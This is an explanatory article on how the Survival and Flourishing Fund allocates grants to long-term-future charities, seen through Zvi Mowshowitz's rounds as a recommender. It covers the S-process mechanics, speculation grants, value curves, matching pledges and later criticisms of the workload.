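# Zvi Mowshowitz on his second round as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund

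## How the fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises wealthy donors on grants to organisations that work on humanity's long-term future, most of them on risks from artificial intelligence. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, finds people to evaluate them and publishes the resulting recommendations, and the donors make the grants. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that had received the money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, set SFF up with Tallinn's support and co-developed its method for dividing money, the "simulation process" or S-process.

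For each round, SFF invites a small group of recommenders to judge the applicants. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, was a recommender in the second half of 2021 and again in 2024. He says he is not part of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how money and time can do the most good. He published a very long account of his first round on 14 December 2021. His second account, *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), is much shorter and mostly records what had changed. It discusses the *Gwern Branwen interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast* (2024), so it came out no earlier than mid-November 2024. He also promised in the post to publish a list of charities the following week, which became *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024).

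The biggest change was in the supply of applicants. In 2021 Mowshowitz could fund everything he thought worth funding, but in 2024 he ran out of money long before he ran out of good applicants. The procedure also changed, but less.

### From application to value curves

Organisations had to apply by 1 July 2024. Their applications went first to a group of "speculators", people with a budget from Tallinn for fast grants. A speculator who liked an application could have SFF pay the organisation a "speculation grant" months before the main round ended.

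The 2021 round did not include this stage. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the programme new when he joined it in January 2022, with $200,000 to direct. By February 2025 the programme had about 40 speculators, including Mowshowitz, with roughly $20 million between them, according to the fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) also required a speculation grant, for the first time, for guaranteed consideration in the main round. Mowshowitz puts the threshold at $10,000. Recommenders had to at least skim every application that cleared it.

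Twelve recommenders took part in three panels, or "tracks", with six in Main, three in Freedom and three in Fairness. SFF added the two smaller tracks for values it thought a single panel might underweight. All three panels could fund any eligible applicant. The 2021 round had a single panel of six recommenders. Tallinn picked them using some rules of thumb (a variety of views, a mix of new and returning people) and a random draw.

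Recommenders could also consider applications that had no speculation grant, and the Fairness panel recommended most of its money for such applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists about 80 recipients, including nine with no speculation grant listed. Eight of those nine received about $1.87 million of the $2.26 million that the Fairness track recommended, so the entry rule barely restricted this panel.

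Each panel held three or four meetings of three hours. Mowshowitz sat in the Freedom track and could discuss applicants with only two other recommenders. In 2021 all six had met together, in three long meetings and an optional fourth. They began by voting on conflicts of interest. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but not fund it. In later meetings they had the discussions the group voted most useful, and the software flagged applicants on whom the recommenders disagreed. Everyone's numbers locked at the end of the last meeting.

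For every applicant, recommenders enter a value curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The 2024 software gave them more freedom over the curve's shape. In 2021 the list of applicants also included a virtual organisation called "hold". Recommenders who thought a dollar would do more good in a later round could rank "hold" above the remaining applicants, and the dollar went back to the funder. Mowshowitz wrote that any of the six recommenders, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. He leaves "hold" out of his 2024 list of steps, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund still mentioned a "hold funding" setting in early 2025.

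Tallinn then decides how much of the budget each recommender directs. Much as the recommenders do, he enters curves, which show how much he values having each recommender direct more money. In 2021 the largest share was about twice the smallest, excluding the money that went to "hold". Recommenders therefore had to enter numbers that would make sense whatever share they got. The funder can also adjust the final amounts or make grants that no recommender proposed.

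Mowshowitz writes that "Jaan Tallinn and other funders" set the shares in 2024, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund names Tallinn as the only funder of that round. The phrase may be left over from 2021, when the funders were Tallinn, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and the Casey and Family Foundation.

### Taking turns with $1,000

Once the shares are set, the software cycles through the recommenders until the shares run out. At each turn, it takes $1,000 from one recommender's share and assigns it to the applicant that recommender values most, given what everyone's shares have already been assigned to. Both rounds worked this way.

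In a small example, two recommenders, A and B, have $2,000 each, and three charities, X, Y and Z, can each use $2,000. The table gives the value of the first and second $1,000 to each charity.

| Charity | A's values | B's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 8 | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |
| Y | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 7, 6 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 5, 4 |

A's first $1,000 goes to X and B's first goes to Z. On the second turn A still prefers X (8) to Y (7), and B still prefers Z. X and Z get $2,000 each, and Y, the only charity both recommenders like, gets nothing.

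Spending the same $4,000 by the average values gives Y $2,000 and X and Z $1,000 each. The two highest averages are Y's, at 7 and 6, followed by the first $1,000 to X and the first $1,000 to Z, at 5 each.

Both recommenders should prefer this second result. By A's numbers, taking turns produced 18 points of value (10 + 8, all from X), while the averages produce 23 (10 from X and 7 + 6 from Y). B's numbers give the same totals. Taking turns loses those five points because each recommender does best by spending on a private favourite and leaving the other to pay for Y.

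Mowshowitz had noticed in 2021 that when several recommenders like the same organisation, whoever pays for it has less left for everything else. He suggested first funding the organisations that most recommenders would support if each had the whole budget. In the example, A would spend $4,000 on X and Y, and B would spend it on Y and Z. Y would get $2,000 first, and X and Z would split the rest equally, as they do with the averages.

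SFF did not adopt that rule, but in 2024 it used a "synthetic mean recommender", which works in the same direction. This simulated recommender's value curves are the average of the twelve real recommenders' curves, and it directs a share of the money alongside them. It accounted for $1.69 million, about 9% of what the round recommended. Three organisations, roughly in Y's position, got their whole recommendation from it: The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and History Lab ($27,000). A zero from the synthetic mean is harder to interpret. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, got $639,000 from the Main track and nothing from the synthetic mean, quite possibly because the Main track had already met the need.

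Averaging has a problem that turn-taking avoids, because the recommenders' numbers have no common unit. Suppose B multiplies every value by ten. Under turn-taking nothing changes, because B's order of preference is the same. But the averages for Z become 50 and 40, those for Y become 38.5 and 33, and those for X stay at 5 and 4, so Z and Y take all the money and X, A's favourite, gets none. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) described the 2024 version as an equally weighted average. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is more careful, stating that the weights give each recommender "an equal amount of influence". That sounds like a correction for scale, though SFF does not give the formula.

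Most of the money is still allocated by turns. Mowshowitz concludes that because each recommender's top priorities get funded, an applicant mostly needs a champion among the recommenders. Opposition has very little effect. In 2024, the Charter Cities Institute received a recommendation of $119,000, all of it from the Freedom track, although two recommenders asked SFF to record publicly that they did not endorse the grant. The 2021 round began with a rule that let a single objector keep a grant off the public list without stopping the payment. The six recommenders voted unanimously to give up that power. They wanted the list to be complete, and Mowshowitz worried that anyone who could veto a listing but didn't would seem to have approved the grant.

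### Settling the speculation grants

A speculation grant works as an advance on whatever the main round later recommends. The organisation then receives only the amount, if any, by which the recommendation exceeds the advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, had received $190,000 when the round recommended $505,000, so it was due another $315,000. The Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance, had received $210,000 when the round recommended $145,000, so it got nothing more but kept the extra $65,000.

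Over the round, speculators had already paid out $3.99 million of the $19.01 million total from the recommenders and the synthetic mean. They had also paid out $0.85 million more than the recommended amounts. More than half of that excess went to the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, which had a speculation grant of $480,000 and a recommendation of $32,000.

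The last step refills the speculators' budgets according to how well they chose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains the calculation with an imaginary speculator who starts with $200,000 and directs $50,000 to one organisation, leaving $150,000. After the main round, the software values the grant using the recommenders' value curves. It counts the most valuable dollar of the round as $1 and every other dollar as some fraction of that. The $50,000 might come to $33,000 on this scale.

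Tallinn chooses a total sum for refilling all the speculators' budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to the value of their grants. If the sum is three times the combined value of those grants on the same scale, the speculator gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and has $249,000 to direct. At that rate, a speculator breaks even when the average dollar of a grant is worth a third of the best dollar in the round. A lower total would raise that threshold and could shrink the programme.

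The speculators only advise on where this money goes and own none of it. But the refill gives them a reason to guess what the recommenders will like. Some people are both speculators and recommenders, as Mowshowitz has been. When the software assesses such a person's speculation grants, it leaves out that person's own value curves.

### How much each round gave

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists grants totaling $9.6 million, with about 92% of the money coming from Tallinn. The total was within the $8–12 million range given in the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021). It excludes the round SFF ran in the first half of 2021.

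In 2024 SFF expected to distribute $5–15 million, but the total came to $19.86 million, made up of $19.01 million in recommendations and the $0.85 million in excess speculation grants.

| Track | Recommenders | Recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $11.78 million | $1.96 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $3.29 million | $1.10 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2.26 million | $0.75 million |
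| Synthetic mean | none | $1.69 million | |

Mowshowitz writes that about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. A third of the Freedom track's total is close to that figure, but SFF breaks the money down only by track, so his share could have been somewhat above or below the average.

The money roughly doubled between his two rounds, but the number of recipients rose from 17 to about 80, so the average recommendation fell from around $565,000 to around $240,000.

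The second round of 2023 was larger than the 2024 round. It came to $21.29 million, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, although a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants had organised $9.62 million of that. Recommendations in the 2025 round, Mowshowitz's third as a recommender, totalled $34.33 million, against an estimate of $10–20 million. For the main round of 2026, SFF reports $63.64 million, against an estimate of $14–28 million, with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, now giving alongside Tallinn.

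## Evaluating more than a hundred charities in limited time

Recommenders in the 2024 round had well over 100 applicants to evaluate, which Mowshowitz compared to playing blitz chess. He had about as much time as in 2021, which had already been too little, and he assumed that almost everyone spent much more time than they had agreed to.

SFF asks recommenders for about 30 hours per round. After his fourth round, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has consistently spent more than this, sometimes several times as much. The 2024 meetings took 9 to 12 hours. If the 30 hours included them, about 20 hours remained for everything else, or ten minutes for each of 120 applications. An hour-long call with one charity would use up the time for six applications.

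### One reading for most applicants

For most organisations, Mowshowitz read the application once and looked at some of the linked documents. If he thought the applicant had very little chance of reaching his bar, he entered his best guess at its value and moved on. He couldn't skip the guess, because even a rough one could move some money through the synthetic mean recommender.

He looked further into the others gradually. He emailed people who might know more about some of them, and arranged calls of 30 to 60 minutes for a number of them. Outside the calls and group discussions, he rarely spent longer than that on an applicant. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped, but "only so much".

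Some applicants quickly gave Mowshowitz a reason to put them in a top tier, which he called "shut up and take my money". He knew he would run out of money before funding that whole tier, so he did little further work on applicants who didn't seem to belong in it.

This makes sense if an extra hour on a middling applicant would rarely lift it to the top. It disadvantages good projects whose merits take an hour to see, and Mowshowitz apologised to those applicants in his post. In 2021, funding an applicant only had to be better than keeping the money, so recommenders mostly looked for reasons to say no. By 2024 he had to quickly find a strong reason to say yes.

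### The signals he trusted

Mowshowitz was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake. Sometimes the signal was that someone he trusted worked on the project or vouched for it. Other times it was a big accomplishment or excellent work that he could verify, often personally.

He admits that this favours insiders ("Oh, hell yes"). He tried to correct for the bias, but doubted that he had corrected enough and didn't know how to solve the problem within this kind of process. The bias can arise even if recommenders don't prefer their friends. Suppose a recommender is comparing two equally good projects and has worked with the person running one of them. The recommender may need only ten minutes to feel confident about that project, but several hours for the other. If each gets ten minutes, only the acquaintance's project will be funded.

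Judging applicants by verifiable work is fairer, since outsiders can do excellent work too. But the recommender has to be able to assess that work, which favours applicants in fields the recommender already knows.

He had the same worry in 2021 and explained it at more length. People who knew insiders were more likely to hear about SFF and to understand what would appeal to it. Recommenders without time to investigate relied on their existing impressions. They were also more comfortable with organisations that belonged to effective altruism, and most of the money in that round went to groups with explicit effective altruist branding. Being too close to a recommender could hurt an organisation, though. Mowshowitz had a conflict of interest with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and he believed this cost it a decent amount of money.

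Knowing the people at a charity could matter a great deal, as it did with Ought, a group building AI tools for research. Mowshowitz thought that much of the other recommenders' enthusiasm came from knowing the people there. He didn't know them, and his first instinct was that the project would do harm. He ended up confused about it but no longer opposed, and Ought received $542,000.

Mowshowitz took a similar shortcut when he invited Emergent Ventures India to apply because he trusted the economist Tyler Cowen, who is behind the Emergent Ventures grants, to spot talented people. The organization had no insider standing in effective altruism but received $115,000.

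Some applicants he passed over in 2021 did better later. He had doubted that the Laboratory for Social Minds at Carnegie Mellon University could carry out its plans. He had also rejected PrivateARPA, a science-funding project, and worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions. His own notes on it had failed to save. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $244,000 for the Carnegie Mellon lab in the first half of 2022 and $200,000 in the second half for PARPA, Inc., apparently the same project as PrivateARPA. The projects may have improved, or the new recommenders may have had different tastes. Either way, an applicant rejected because recommenders lacked time has a good reason to try again, and Mowshowitz still thinks applying is well worth the effort for outsiders.

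In 2021 he also proposed paying other people to investigate every applicant before the recommenders started, and later to look more closely at those in line for large grants. These assistants would also put the key facts into a consistent form, answer recommenders' questions and check their notes for mistakes. He said he would hire such help if he served again. His main worry was that evaluations would drift towards whatever the assistants could assess.

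The plan would probably have helped outsiders most, because recommenders know least about them at the start. Mowshowitz doesn't mention any hired investigators in his 2024 account. By 2026 SFF had built AI into its software, including suggestions for improving recommenders' notes. He found the AI tools a big help, but an AI summary of an application can't replace the word of someone he has trusted for years. He still thought the round could have made better use of human assistants.

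### Whether the applicants had improved

Mowshowitz writes that applications were consistently better in 2024 than in 2021. But the two pools aren't comparable, because in 2024 the $10,000 speculation-grant threshold had removed many weak applications before he saw them. In 2021 he had to deal with all of them, including a proposal to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing.

A filter like this raises the average quality of applications even if no applicant gets better. If 50 out of 100 applications deserve a close look and speculators turn away 40 of the other 50, the share that deserves one rises from 50% to 83%. Mowshowitz names the filter as one reason for the higher quality, and he had seen what it kept out because he was a speculator himself.

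It is hard to tell how strict the filter was in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund states that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, but this figure leaves out applicants who were never evaluated, so it does not show what share passed the filter. The filter can also introduce the insider problem at an earlier stage, because Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, and an unknown applicant has to persuade one of them before the recommenders are required to consider its application.

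The filter can't have caused the increase in applicants, since it only removes them. Mowshowitz describes the growth loosely, once as "more than twice" as many applications as in 2021 and once as "several times more" charities. If there were 120 in 2024, the 2021 figure would be under 60 by the first description and perhaps 30 or 40 by the second.

Mowshowitz had enough money in 2021 but ran out in 2024. A filter can't create charities worth funding, so the number of good applicants very likely rose. Some of that improvement probably came from good organisations that had a new reason to apply, rather than from the same charities getting better at their work. In 2021 he guessed that some strong organisations had stayed away because they didn't need the money. By 2024 other major funders had pulled out of entire areas, and nearly everyone wanted to expand.

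### ALLFED in both rounds

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on cheap, practical ways to feed people after a nuclear war or a similar catastrophe. In 2021 Mowshowitz made a rough calculation and concluded that funding it was a very good investment, even with a small chance of success.

The group was unsure whether ALLFED could grow or whether one person produced most of its value, whether it should now leave the field to academics, and whether its food technologies would work. Some recommenders also had a vaguer concern about honesty, and the concrete example they found was ALLFED's estimate of the annual probability of nuclear war.

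ALLFED had averaged the probabilities from a survey without adjusting the average over time. But every year without a war is evidence for the lower estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%, and both seem equally credible. The average for the first year is 5.5%. The chance of 20 years without a war is 82% if the first expert is right and 12% if the second is. So after 20 peaceful years the 10% estimate looks much less credible, and the average falls to about 2.2%. Using 5.5% throughout gives a 68% chance of war within 20 years, while averaging the two experts' 20-year risks gives 53%.

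Someone had pointed out the error to ALLFED, and ALLFED hadn't fixed it. Mowshowitz did his own calculation of the charity's impact, found that the grant was still clearly worthwhile, and imposed only a moderate penalty. He thought funders were partly to blame because they reward charities for producing the largest possible impact figures. He also suspected that recommenders would have taken a correction as an admission that ALLFED had inflated its numbers, and held it against the charity. ALLFED received $979,000, the third-largest total of the round, though he believed the dispute had cost it a substantial sum.

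After Mowshowitz published his account, Dave Denkenberger of ALLFED contacted him, and they talked on the phone for several hours. Mowshowitz also emailed the person who had found the mistake. He came to believe that ALLFED had failed to understand the error and had not acted in bad faith. ALLFED corrected its estimate, and he was satisfied with the result.

Clearing up one question about one charity took several hours, after the round was over. In 2024 he had at most an hour on the phone with any applicant. The calls had also left open whether the food technologies would work. In 2021 he had asked people better placed to judge, though not as hard as he thought he should have, and they mostly didn't know either.

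In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $113,000 for ALLFED, less than an eighth of the 2021 amount. It attributes $65,000 to the Freedom track, $49,000 to the synthetic mean recommender and nothing to the other two tracks. Over 40% of the money therefore came from averaging twelve people's values, and some of those people probably entered theirs after a single reading.

SFF had recommended $1,159,000 for ALLFED in the first half of 2023, so the doubts from 2021 probably don't explain the drop. By 2024 ALLFED faced much stronger competition. Its recommendation fell again in 2025, to $30,000, but in 2026 Moskovitz alone accounted for $562,000. Given these swings, a charity's result seems to depend heavily on who the recommenders and funders are and who else applies.

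### The workload in 2026

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) warned donors that the SFF process was "highly time constrained". The time constraints were worse in the next round. In mid-2026 a first-time recommender in the Main track, whom a fellow recommender calls Zach, published a long criticism titled *SFF is very suboptimal*.

SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but Mowshowitz found that the required tasks alone took much longer. One was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. He also thought that recommenders who put in more time tended, indirectly, to get more money to allocate, which gave them a reason to do more than SFF required.

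The applications were so long that Zach probably didn't read any in full. Recommenders often worked from AI summaries, and Zach would have preferred shorter applications that people actually read. The software made it hard to move between applications, often hid the names applicants had chosen for themselves, and sometimes deleted changes to notes.

Most recommenders were new to the job and had little training, and some misunderstood the value curves they were entering. They also lacked much of what professional grantmakers know about particular organisations, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. A new recommender might, for example, come across the old complaint about ALLFED's nuclear war estimate and never learn that the charity had fixed it.

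Zach still considered SFF "substantially net-positive". Zach guessed that its funding decisions probably achieved more than half of what a better system could do with the same money, though the funders hadn't yet made that year's decisions. Another recommender from the round endorsed the whole post. Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid, but his overall view of SFF remained positive.

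Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates SFF, replied in the comments that there were about 200 proposals in 2026, compared with about 120 in 2025. Recommenders had to skim all of them but only had to form opinions on 50, and they could divide up the deeper investigations by claiming proposals in the software. The rest of the required work was the same as the year before.

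Ethan also disputed some of the details. Staff had written the confusing names by hand because many organisations have similar ones. The edit log showed that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text, and Zach could restore all four. A bug had made the skimming task impossible to complete for three proposals, and SFF fixed it within a day of hearing about it.

Zach had also complained that applicants waited five months from the deadline for a decision. Ethan pointed to the speculation grants, which totaled over $8 million in April and May. Ethan thought a shorter application form would attract more low-effort applications, which would take attention away from serious ones.

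The reply makes the software problems seem less serious, although Ethan conceded that the company doesn't consistently produce excellent, bug-free software. The company had been trying to improve for some time, and in 2024 it advertised for an engineer to work on the evaluation software at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. But Ethan didn't argue that the work fits into 30 hours. Fifty opinions at half an hour each would take 25 hours, not counting skimming or meetings.

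Training wouldn't be enough to fix this. Mowshowitz had taken part in three rounds before the 2026 one and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt very short of time. He could not keep over 200 applications in his head, even with extensive notes, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He blamed part of the problem on procedures that made recommenders go through all the applications several times with little benefit.

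The separate tracks don't much reduce the number of charities each recommender has to evaluate. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), recommenders "crossed track boundaries substantially" in 2025. SFF divided the work more clearly in the theme rounds it announced for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each has its own expert recommenders, who see only the applications for that theme. But SFF planned these rounds before Zach's criticism, and they don't change the main round. For the main round, Ethan promised to collect feedback, interview recommenders and look for the most useful improvements over the following months.

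### Lightcone Commons

Zach hoped SFF's funders would switch to a new system that Oliver Habryka was about to launch. Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure and was a recommender alongside Mowshowitz in 2021. The system, Lightcone Commons, opened to applicants in summer 2026. Its first round was expected to distribute about $20 million, with applications due in late August and recommendations in late October. Tallinn and Moskovitz both planned to take part as funders.

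Lightcone Commons keeps the basic method of the S-process but changes much of the application and review process. Applicants answer only four questions. They don't need a speculation grant to be considered on equal terms, and a screening team reads every application. Evaluators, who do the job of SFF's recommenders, can ignore applications outside their fields. In later rounds, they will also be able to see comments that earlier evaluators chose to share, so less knowledge should be lost between rounds.

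Habryka estimates a higher workload than SFF does. A new evaluator should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. Evaluators get a fee of 2% of the money they direct.

Mowshowitz signed up as an evaluator for the first round and planned to skip anything outside his core interests by default. This should give him more time for the applicants he does consider. It may not help outsiders much, since a newcomer in a field that few evaluators cover could pass the screening and still find nobody willing to look further.

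## Setting the size of each grant

Recommenders enter value curves instead of naming a sum, so the size of a grant depends on the shape of the curve. In 2021 the available curves favoured applicants that asked for a lot of money.

### The three settings of 2021

For each applicant, a recommender entered the value of the first dollar and the amount at which more money would stop being useful, called the "last useful dollar". A third setting, concavity, controlled how much the line between those two points curved. By default the line was straight.

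Suppose a recommender values a charity's first dollar at 10 and runs out of money at a cut-off of 5. The charity then gets money until the value of its next dollar has dropped to 5. If that value falls in a straight line to zero, this happens halfway to the last useful dollar. In general, if the first dollar is worth V, the cut-off is C and the value reaches zero after L dollars, the grant is L × (1 − C/V).

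| Last useful dollar | Grant | Value of the 100,000th dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | 7.5 |
| $500,000 | $250,000 | 8 |

A charity that could make good use of exactly $200,000 therefore got half of that if the recommender entered $200,000. To get the full amount, it had to persuade the recommender that it could use $400,000. Mowshowitz thought a weak justification might be enough, such as not needing to raise money the following year.

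A large request could outweigh a difference in quality. A charity whose first dollar is worth 7, but which can supposedly use $500,000, gets about $143,000, while the charity in the first row, whose first dollar is worth 10, gets $100,000.

Recommenders could use concavity to keep the value high for longer and then make it drop steeply. If the value is 10 × (1 − (x/200,000)⁴), where x is the amount already given, the charity in the first row gets about $168,000. Mowshowitz considered an extreme bend a rather dishonest trick, because the recommender would be working backwards from the grant they wanted. The curve also couldn't have a kink, and he thought the real value of money to a charity often has one, at the point where the charity could spend more but doesn't much need it.

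He wished he had given more to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians whose work he thought might help with AI safety, and he blamed the default curve for his decision. The institute had asked for what he considered a reasonable amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $450,000 for it.

The recommenders also kept their numbers close together. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates would have differed by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered any like that. If the best charity's first dollar is worth 1,000 and the cut-off is still 5, the charity gets 99.5% of the most it could usefully spend. With more honest numbers, the best charities would have received nearly everything they could claim to use, so the size of the claim would still have mattered a great deal.

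### Applicants ask for more

In his 2021 account, Mowshowitz listed ten things that would help an organisation get money from SFF. He was describing the incentives and didn't want organisations to behave this way. The first item was to apply. It also helped to ask for a lot of money and have a credible case for being able to spend it. The organisation's story should be legible, meaning that an outsider could quickly understand and verify it, and it should fit a cause that funders already recognised. The organisation needed to seem competent and committed to that cause. Knowing insiders helped, provided that no recommender had to withdraw over a conflict of interest. The organisation should also avoid obvious risks of harm, associations that made people uncomfortable, and being caught lying.

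He worried that the incentive to ask for more would encourage charities to grow beyond the size at which they work well, since spending one grant helps to justify the next. They also have little reason to close once they have done their job. In 2021 the recommenders told a few recipients not to feel obliged to spend their money soon, but Mowshowitz didn't know whether this would help.

In 2024 Mowshowitz saw many applications that matched his advice. The applicants asked for large sums, often far more than their organisations had ever spent, and told legible stories with credible connections and no apparent downside. He treats this as a consequence of his post, which he doesn't regret.

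He infers this but gives no figures for requests before and after the post, and requests could have grown anyway as other funders withdrew. The new speculation-grant requirement may also have favoured legible applications, because speculators can approve them faster.

Mowshowitz went through the applications once more just to check whether the request was reasonable for each organisation. He tried to reward modest requests and give no advantage to aggressive ones. He paid particular attention to whether the applicant wanted full or partial funding, how long the money was meant to last, and whether the applicant planned to grow faster than is usually wise.

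These details can make identical charities look very different. A charity that spends $400,000 a year could ask for half of next year's budget ($200,000) or for two full years ($800,000). If recommenders in 2021 had taken those figures as the last useful dollar, the straight line would have produced grants of $100,000 and $400,000.

The 2024 software made such corrections much easier by letting recommenders build each curve from straight segments. Mowshowitz's example is "Acme", an imaginary organisation that should, with very high priority, get $100,000 but little or nothing more. A recommender can value Acme at 10 up to $100,000 and at zero beyond that. With a cut-off of 5, Acme gets $100,000 even if it asks for $500,000. The default line of 2021 would have given it $250,000.

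With a curve like this, the recommender nearly sets the grant directly. Acme gets its $100,000 whether the cut-off is 2 or 9, so the amount barely depends on how much money is available. If Acme could use more, the recommender can add a lower segment, say a value of 4 from $100,000 to $300,000. Acme then gets the extra money only if the cut-off falls below 4. In 2021 Mowshowitz thought smooth curves helped by correcting large biases in how people instinctively want to give. With the newer curves, recommenders have to do more of that correction themselves.

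He still guesses that applicants should ask for a bit more, though it helps less than it did and he knows it backfired with at least one recommender. One reason it may still work is that the most generous recommender has the most influence on a grant's size, so an applicant only has to convince one person. Suppose two recommenders use the straight line from the first example, but one thinks a charity can use $200,000 and the other $500,000. The first stops paying when the total reaches $100,000, and the second continues to $250,000. Mowshowitz had noticed this with ALLFED in 2021, when recommenders disagreed about how much it could use and the largest figure decided the grant.

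### Misstated curves in 2026

More flexible curves help only if recommenders enter what they believe. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach describes a smart and experienced colleague who initially got this wrong. This person's curves gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. When Zach objected, the colleague changed the curves so that some applicants could use more. Zach believes that curves clearly didn't match a recommender's views in several cases, and that most of the problems were subtler.

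A commenter who had served in the same round suspected that the example was about them and thought the $1.7 million figure "made more sense in context", but didn't explain the context. Perhaps the recommender expected to direct only about $2 million, and so had little reason to think about larger grants.

But recommenders don't learn their shares until the end, and the 2026 main round distributed more than twice the top of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimate. SFF lists about $3.7 million for Lightcone Infrastructure and $3 million for Oath Technologies, counting both funders' money. A recommender whose curves all reached zero at $1.7 million would have stopped contributing well before those totals.

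Matching pledges caused more confusion. SFF introduced them in 2025, when they made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million in recommendations that it reported. An applicant can choose to receive part of its money as a matching pledge, which it claims by raising donations elsewhere. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of a "Beta Institute" that wants $35,000 as an ordinary grant and then two dollars for each dollar it raises, on up to $50,000 of donations. If the round recommends $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 outright and has to raise $32,500 to claim the other $65,000.

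Applicants that opt in also get a boost in the main calculation. The software works out everyone's grants without matching. For each applicant, it then uses the recommenders' curves to find the value of the grant alone and the expected value of the grant plus the outside donations. It divides the second value by the first to get a "leverage multiplier", multiplies the applicant's curves by it, and works out the grants again.

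The boost therefore depends on the value of money beyond the original grant, which a recommender may not have thought about. For example, a single recommender might value the first dollar to a charity at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $400,000. With a cut-off of 5, the charity gets $200,000. If it takes the whole grant as a one-to-one matching pledge and is certain to raise another $200,000, the total value rises by a third, so the multiplier is 1.33. The first dollar then counts as 13.3, and the grant grows to $250,000 if the cut-off stays the same.

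Now suppose the recommender wanted to give the charity $200,000, and entered a value of 10 up to that amount and zero beyond it. This curve assigns no value to the outside donations, so the multiplier is 1 and the charity gets no boost for agreeing to raise them.

Zach guessed that most recommenders didn't really understand matching pledges. SFF explained the details only at the very end, and several people had probably left the settings at their defaults. Applicants also couldn't really predict what opting in would do. These are Zach's impressions, but Ethan, replying for SFF, doesn't dispute them.

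### How much charities should pay

Requests also depend on what charities pay their staff. In 2024, according to Mowshowitz, other recommenders paid a lot of attention to salaries and expenses and worried that they might be too high. He thought this made obvious sense, since the same money might otherwise pay for two similar projects. But he worries more that charities pay too little to attract the best people, and that tight budgets make their staff less productive. Paying someone $150,000 instead of $100,000 is a better deal if the higher salary attracts a person who gets twice as much done.

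He thinks low pay is an especially serious problem for charities working on AI, because most of their staff could work for AI companies. People who cared mainly about money would already have left, but those who stay can't accept too large a pay cut.

His example is Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and researcher. Listeners to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast learned that Gwern had been living extremely cheaply, which Mowshowitz thinks made him much less productive. Gwern seemed to receive support soon afterward. The case shows how thrift can waste a talented person's time, but Gwern was working independently, so it is weak evidence of what charities pay. Mowshowitz gives no salary figures, and he doesn't explain how a recommender could tell a salary that attracts better people from one that is just high.

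He also tried to worry less than others about what share of a charity's costs SFF should fairly cover. In 2021 he thought SFF paid more than its fair share for Alpenglow, which helped people with useful ideas get access to those in power. In 2024 he still couldn't ignore the question, because a funder that always covers a charity's shortfall gives other funders a reason to contribute less.

### Grants that other recommenders oppose

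Because one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded, the S-process is exposed to the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides whether the action happens. Suppose a project is harmful, and each recommender independently has a 20% chance of mistakenly wanting to fund it. With six recommenders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 74%. With twelve, it is 93%.

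The risk is probably lower in practice, because recommenders talk to each other. In 2021 some of them initially wanted to fund several organisations that others thought harmful, and many of those organisations ended up with nothing. A shortage of money also helps, since a harmful project then has to look better than many good ones to get funded. But the separate tracks in 2024 made discussion a weaker safeguard.

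Mowshowitz generally doesn't favour vetoes, and thinks people are usually too quick to stop others from acting. But he felt that the S-process went too far the other way, because it hardly distinguished between a recommender who found a project unimpressive and one who thought it dangerous. In 2021 he proposed letting recommenders enter negative values that their colleagues could see, and leaving the colleagues to decide how much weight to give the objection. He wanted them to distinguish between being persuaded by someone's reasons and deferring to that person's conclusion.

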